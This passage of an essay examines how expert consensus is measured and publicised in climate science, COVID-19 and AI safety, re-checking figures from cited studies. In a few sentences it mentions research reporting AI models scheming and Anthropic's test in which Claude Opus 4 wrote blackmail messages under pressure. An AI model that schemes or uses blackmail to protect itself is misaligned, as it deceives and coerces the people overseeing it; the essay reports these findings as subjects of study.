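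Counting papers, like counting posts, gives more weight to people who publish more. Climate researchers can largely rule this problem out because other methods gave the same result. *24 errors* cites a survey in which 97% of actively publishing climate scientists agreed that humans were significantly raising global temperatures, and an analysis of scientists' public statements that also found 97% agreement.

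Different methods of measuring consensus might well give different results for AI. A small, overlapping set of researchers writes most of the papers that report scheming by AI models, and a researcher who doubts that models scheme has little reason to publish a paper on the subject every year. A count of abstracts could therefore show near-unanimity on a question that divides researchers.

### Contrarians in the news

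*Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) studied whether news coverage reflected the consensus. It counted how many of about 100,000 English-language articles on climate change named any of 386 prominent opponents of the consensus, whom it called contrarians, and how many named any of the 386 most-cited climate scientists. It repeated the count with only the 224 contrarians who had published research on climate change and the 224 most-cited scientists.

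| People compared | Outlets | Articles naming contrarians | Articles naming scientists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 386 in each group | All | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| 386 in each group | 30 mainstream outlets | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| 224 in each group | All | 16,670 | 15,896 |
| 224 in each group | 30 mainstream outlets | 1,619 | 2,235 |

With everyone and every outlet included, contrarians appeared in 49% more articles than scientists. But among published researchers in mainstream outlets, scientists appeared in 38% more. Both results are correct, and someone could use either one to argue that the media favour a side. (The paper describes the difference among published researchers across all outlets as 1%, but the counts give about 5%.)

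The groups were also bound to differ in visibility. The contrarians were people who had spoken at conferences, written a contrarian report or been profiled by a website that tracks climate disinformation, so many were listed because they were outspoken. The scientists were listed because they were cited in journals. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020), in *Addendum*, acknowledge that it would be circular merely to show that the contrarians were more visible. They also note that the contrarians included politicians and business people, and that eight people met the criteria for both groups. They did not examine why an article named someone, so an article explaining why a contrarian was wrong could add to his measured visibility.

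The uneven spread of coverage is the result that carries over best to AI. Contrarians appeared in an average of 104 articles each, but half appeared in 22 or fewer. A few well-known people received much of the attention, as also happens in popular videos about AI and extinction.

AI researchers would be much harder to sort into two such groups. The 224 climate scientists had 7.6 times as many citations as the 224 contrarians, so scientific standing in that field is a fairly good guide to which side someone is on. In AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, but they disagree sharply about the risk of an AI catastrophe, so a reader who trusts only distinguished researchers still has to choose between them.

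### What people do with the number

Many campaigners expected that people would support action on climate change once they knew how strongly scientists agreed. Psychologists call this idea the gateway belief model. People's estimate of expert agreement influences what they believe and how much they worry, which in turn influence whether they support action. Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming* quotes the same reasoning in reverse, that if the public thinks scientists disagree, "we might as well wait until the scientists work it out".

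The largest international test supports the beginning of this chain better than the end. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 10,527 people to read one of three messages. One stated that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, another added that 88% agree it is a crisis, and the third was a control. Before reading, participants underestimated the 97% figure by an average of 12 percentage points.

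The table shows the effect of the 97% message in standard deviations. The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen reader of the message would score higher than a randomly chosen person in the control group, assuming the answers in each group follow a bell curve. A chance of 50% would mean no effect.

| Outcome | Effect | Chance of scoring higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 63% |
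| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 53% |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 51% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The effect on support for action was too small to distinguish from zero. Većkalov and colleagues conclude that reading such a message once is probably not enough to change people's views on major policies. The participants were not representative of their countries and were unusually well educated, with 68% holding a degree.

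The legal scholar Dan Kahan, a critic of the gateway belief model, argues that people accept or reject evidence according to their group's values. If so, telling people about the scientific consensus should drive political groups further apart. But in the 27-country test, people on the right and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates of the consensus at least as much as others did, mainly because they had started further from the true figure. Kahan's objection may still apply to policy, because people can learn what scientists think without changing how they vote.

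When participants were also told that 88% of experts consider climate change a crisis, their belief, worry and support for action did not change further. They had underestimated that figure by only four points, so there was little to correct. Većkalov and colleagues also suggest that 88% may not be high enough to persuade people. Few survey results on AI come close to that figure. About 70% of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, which was one of the survey's clearer majorities.

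People may also believe a consensus figure that is wrong. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, researchers told some participants that 97% of climate scientists agreed and others that only 63% did. Other participants read that agreement about genetically modified food was high or low. As the title indicates, people's beliefs shifted when their idea of the consensus changed. An invented figure for agreement among AI researchers could therefore influence people too, and without a survey nobody could show that it was false.

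### One laureate against twenty-four

COVID-19 let researchers study a dispute on social media while scientists were still publishing the evidence. *Misrepresenting Scientific Consensus on COVID-19* (Efstratiou and Caulfield, 2021) used winners of the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine as a rough stand-in for experts. Of the 25 living laureates it found who had publicly expressed an opinion on COVID-19 vaccines, 24 supported them and one, Luc Montagnier, opposed them.

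Before the pandemic, about 4% of tweets that mentioned any of the 25 mentioned Montagnier, as expected if all of them were equally famous. Among tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, 13,971 mentioned him and 787 mentioned only the others. Efstratiou and Caulfield report that Twitter amplified dissent by a factor of 426, meaning that tweets mentioned Montagnier 426 times as often as they mentioned the average supporter of the vaccines. This factor corresponds to $rm$ in the visibility formula.

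But the formula printed in the paper divides the dissenter's share of tweets, 94.7%, by his share of the laureates, 4%, which gives about 24, not 426. For tweets about COVID-19 in general, it gives 16 instead of the reported 43. The formula can't produce 426 here, because someone who makes up 4% of a group can't be overrepresented more than 25 times. Both measures of amplification are legitimate, but reading 426 as the factor by which Twitter exaggerated the share of dissenting scientists overstates it 18 times.

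The other difficulty is that the dissent came from only one man. His mentions surged after two interviews. In one he claimed that the virus was man-made, and in the other that vaccines were creating new variants. Some of the tweets criticised him. In a hand-checked sample, about 13% of the tweets that the study's program had counted as dissent supported the consensus. The study is good evidence that a distinguished scientist with an unusual opinion can dominate a discussion, but it can't show how often this happens.

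*Here's Your Evidence* (Efstratiou et al., 2024), the larger follow-up, used preprints instead of laureates. The researchers collected about 25,000 COVID-19 preprints and 1.24 million tweets that mentioned them. For each of four topics, they read 200 abstracts and judged whether the conclusions supported official guidance or a contrarian view. They classified Twitter users as contrarian or non-contrarian, mainly by whom those users retweeted.

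| Topic | Preprints with contrarian conclusions | Tweets from contrarian users | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccines | 4.2% | 45.4% | 10.8 |
| Dangers of COVID-19 | 5.8% | 29.6% | 5.1 |
| Limiting transmission | 6.5% | 21.7% | 3.3 |
| Drug treatments | 23.8% | 51.3% | 2.2 |

The ratio for vaccines is imprecise because, after the researchers set aside unclear abstracts, 4.2% was only six or seven papers. The true share could easily be anywhere from 2 to 9%, so the ratio could be as low as 5 or higher than 20. The ratio also compares two different things, what papers concluded and who tweeted about them. A contrarian user may share a paper that supports vaccines in order to attack it.

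Comparing the papers themselves avoids that problem. The median contrarian paper received 193 mentions on Twitter, compared with 28 for the median paper supporting official guidance. If one picks a paper of each kind at random, the contrarian paper has a 68.5% chance of having more mentions. In their list of main findings, Efstratiou and colleagues describe contrarian papers as "69% more likely" to receive more mentions, but this understates the difference, because 68.5% is more than twice the other paper's 31.5% chance.

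Surprising results about AI may spread in the same way, whichever side they favour. People eagerly shared Apple's paper on reasoning models and METR's trial in which AI tools slowed developers down, both of which contradicted a popular belief. But a surprising result is contrarian only if there is a consensus for it to contradict.

### Two declarations and several ways to count

In autumn 2020, scientists signed two rival statements about the pandemic. The Great Barrington Declaration called for protecting people at high risk and opposed broad lockdowns. The John Snow Memorandum argued that targeted protection might be impossible and that aiming for herd immunity through infection was unethical. Many people called the Great Barrington position fringe.

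Ioannidis (2022), in *Citation impact and social media visibility*, argued that social media might have created this impression. He found that 21 of the 47 key Great Barrington signatories (45%) and 15 of the 34 key John Snow signatories (44%) were among the most-cited scientists. But in April 2021 the median John Snow signatory had 31,600 Twitter followers, while the median Great Barrington signatory had none, because he could find no account for 28 of the 47.

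Ioannidis set out to test whether the Great Barrington Declaration represented a minority view among experts, but he measured how eminent its signatories were. In *The epidemiologists and the Kardashians, and the difficulty of introducing satire* (2022), the statistician Andrew Gelman identified this as the study's main flaw. Even if only 1% of epidemiologists supported a declaration, its organisers could find 47 distinguished people to sign it. The same objection applies to lists of prominent signatories on statements about AI.

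Twitter was also only one of the places where people shared the declarations. *John Ioannidis vs. the "science Kardashian"* (Orac, 2022), a hostile blog post by the surgeon David Gorski, quotes a response to the paper. According to that response, people had shared Great Barrington's website over 700,000 times on Facebook and John Snow's about 10,000 times. By November 2021, Great Barrington's website also claimed 15,019 signatures from medical and public health scientists, though it published details for only a few hundred of them, compared with 4,200 names for John Snow. Either declaration could look dominant depending on the count, and none of the counts shows what most experts thought.

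Ioannidis also calculated each prominent signatory's "Kardashian index", which began as a joke about scientists who are more famous than their work deserves. It divides a scientist's Twitter followers by the number that would be typical for someone with $C$ citations:

$$K = \frac{\text{followers}}{43.3\,C^{0.32}}$$

A score above 5 supposedly indicates too much fame. Ioannidis reported scores from 363 to 2,569 for the 13 signatories with over 50,000 followers. However, those scores match the formula only if $C$ is each person's h-index, which combines how many papers someone has written with how often others cite them and is much smaller than their citation total. Using the citation totals in the same table gives scores from about 64 to 521. These are still far above 5, but the error makes the scientists look several times more overexposed than the formula implies.

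Ioannidis had himself made the better argument in *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era*, that the number of signatories should not decide scientific truth. A survey of a defined group of epidemiologists would have answered his original question directly.

### Comparing the fields

The table compares the fields on six points that affect how easily a few people can distort the apparent consensus. Each entry is a generalisation with many exceptions.

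| | Climate change | COVID-19 | AI safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has anyone measured expert agreement? | Yes, in several ways | Roughly, on some topics | On general risk, but rarely on particular findings |
| Does peer review come before public debate? | Usually | Often not | Often not |
| Who produces the research? | Mainly universities and public bodies | Universities, public bodies and drug companies | AI companies, non-profits, universities and government institutes |
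| Are researchers among the loudest voices? | On the consensus side, sometimes | Yes, on both sides | Yes, on several sides |
| How quickly do findings go out of date? | Slowly | Within months, for some | Within months, for many |
| Do owners of large platforms build the technology? | No | No | Yes |

With both COVID-19 and AI, people often argued about papers before reviewers had assessed them. Peer-reviewed venues had published about 53% of the COVID-19 preprints that Efstratiou and colleagues collected by November 2022. The share was 43.5% for the preprints that Tran and colleagues found in comments on AI to US agencies. A journal can retract a bad paper, although Efstratiou and colleagues cite research showing that retraction notices get little attention compared with the original articles. A company's blog post has no journal to retract it, so any correction depends on the company or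 its critics.

AI companies, like drug companies, fund tests of their own products. Regulators review a vaccine's trials before allowing it on the market, but an AI company can publish an alarming or reassuring result about its own model without that kind of review. Outsiders can't always repeat the work, because the company controls access to the model and sometimes withholds the most informative evidence.

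Checking credentials is also less useful in AI. Of the 386 climate contrarians, 162 had no paper in the database of climate research that Petersen and colleagues used, so a reader could dismiss many of them as outsiders. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger had both worked on the systems they were warning about, but so had many people who thought their warnings exaggerated. Knowing that someone is an AI researcher doesn't show whether their view is common in the field.

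Rapid AI progress causes problems even for a well-designed survey. Cook and colleagues could combine papers from 21 years because they all addressed the same main claim, that humans are warming the planet. If METR's seven-month doubling time holds, models' time horizons grow about elevenfold in two years, so a review of papers from the past two years would combine findings about very different systems. Researchers might agree in June that a model resorts to blackmail under pressure, and by December its developer might have replaced it with one that doesn't.

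Platform ownership is the clearest difference, but its effects are unknown. Elon Musk controls both X and the company that develops the Grok models, Google owns YouTube and develops Gemini, and Meta owns Facebook and develops its own models. These companies have an interest in what people think about AI, and they control the ranking of posts about it. The most-viewed warning of 2026, Coxon's thread, spread on X, but this doesn't prove that X treats such warnings fairly, because Coxon criticised two of its owner's competitors. Researchers could test for favouritism by comparing the reach of similar criticisms of Grok and Claude from accounts of similar size, if X gave them the data.

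### When the other fields looked more like AI

The comparison is unfair to AI in one respect, because it measures a young field against the settled parts of older ones. In 1990, the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) concluded that natural variability could account for much of the observed warming, and that scientists would probably need at least another decade to detect the human effect unequivocally. Scientists already agreed that greenhouse gases warm the planet, but not on whether that warming could be detected yet or how bad it would become.

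Someone who insisted on 97% agreement among experts before taking climate change seriously would have wrongly ignored it in 1990. People worried about AI can reasonably cite this example, but it shows only that a warning can be right before most experts accept it. Many warnings turn out to be wrong, and people rarely remember those, so the climate example can't show how likely the AI warnings are to be right.

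The first months of COVID-19 resemble AI even more closely. Scientists relied heavily on preprints because journals couldn't keep up. According to *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research*, other researchers cited 57.9% of COVID-19 preprints at least once between January and October 2020, compared with 21.5% of preprints on other subjects. Results went out of date quickly, and experts argued in public about studies that nobody had yet repeated.

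Official advice changed too. The World Health Organization did not recommend masks for the general public until June 2020. Efstratiou and colleagues judged every preprint by the guidance in force when they read it, well over two years after some of the preprints appeared. A preprint from March 2020 that doubted the value of masks for the public would therefore count as contrarian, even though it agreed with official advice at the time. A platform that promoted the official position that spring would have promoted advice that health authorities later reversed.

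Disputes about climate change and vaccines became easier to settle as evidence about the same planet or vaccines accumulated. Climate scientists gained more decades of measurements. Vaccine researchers ran trials with tens of thousands of participants, then followed millions of vaccinated people. AI researchers can also repeat experiments, often at much lower cost, but they study systems that companies keep replacing. They may agree on testing methods, or on how training produces certain behaviour, sooner than on how dangerous the newest model is. The claim that a future system could cause human extinction is even harder to settle, because no safe experiment could confirm it.

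A lack of consensus doesn't make AI unique. However, the comparison with climate science and vaccine research is a weaker basis for predicting that AI will follow the same path, because researchers in those fields had a more stable subject to agree about.

### Remedies that need a consensus first

Telling the public what experts agree on only makes sense if they do agree. On climate change they do, and telling people so corrects a real mistake about expert opinion. Announcing a consensus today about METR's graph or the blackmail experiment could mislead people about what experts think.

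Advice about balance in journalism also depends on how expert opinion is divided. Petersen and colleagues want journalists to give climate contrarians less attention, because quoting one person from each side makes a 97 to 3 split look even. In AI, presenting opinion as evenly split is sometimes about right. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, almost equal shares of researchers preferred slower and faster progress. Quoting one researcher from each group would represent those answers quite well, but would leave out those who preferred the current pace.

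Efstratiou and Caulfield suggest that platforms should give more exposure to scientists who support the consensus. To do this for AI, someone at the platform would have to decide which researchers support the consensus. At X, YouTube or Facebook, that person would work for a company with its own AI models to sell. A wrong choice could also hide critics who turn out to be right.

Other remedies don't require consensus. A platform can limit how much of a feed one prolific account fills, regardless of the views it posts, as the Bluesky experiment did. Journalists can check whether five experts are relying on the same study. Researchers can put the 50% success rate in the same sentence as the time horizon, so that anyone who copies the sentence also copies the condition. Anyone can correct a misquoted blackmail rate from Anthropic's published results, even if experts disagree about what the study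 means.

With a survey of researchers, journalists can report expert disagreement accurately even if there is no consensus. They could report the median estimate of extinction risk and the share of researchers who gave much higher ones. But if the gateway belief model applies here, people who hear that experts disagree may decide to wait, even though a small and disputed risk of extinction could be a good reason to act. None of the consensus experiments described here tested how to convey expert disagreement without implying that action can wait.

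AI researchers may already agree on narrower claims. The climate consensus is also fairly narrow, since the 97% figure refers to agreement that humans are causing climate change, while 88% of surveyed IPCC authors call it a crisis. A survey might find that nearly all AI researchers accept that Claude Opus 4 wrote blackmail messages in Anthropic's test, but that far fewer think the test predicts what models will do in ordinary use. Publishing both figures would show where researchers disagree, and if only the first were published, campaigners could present agreement about the test result as agreement about the danger.
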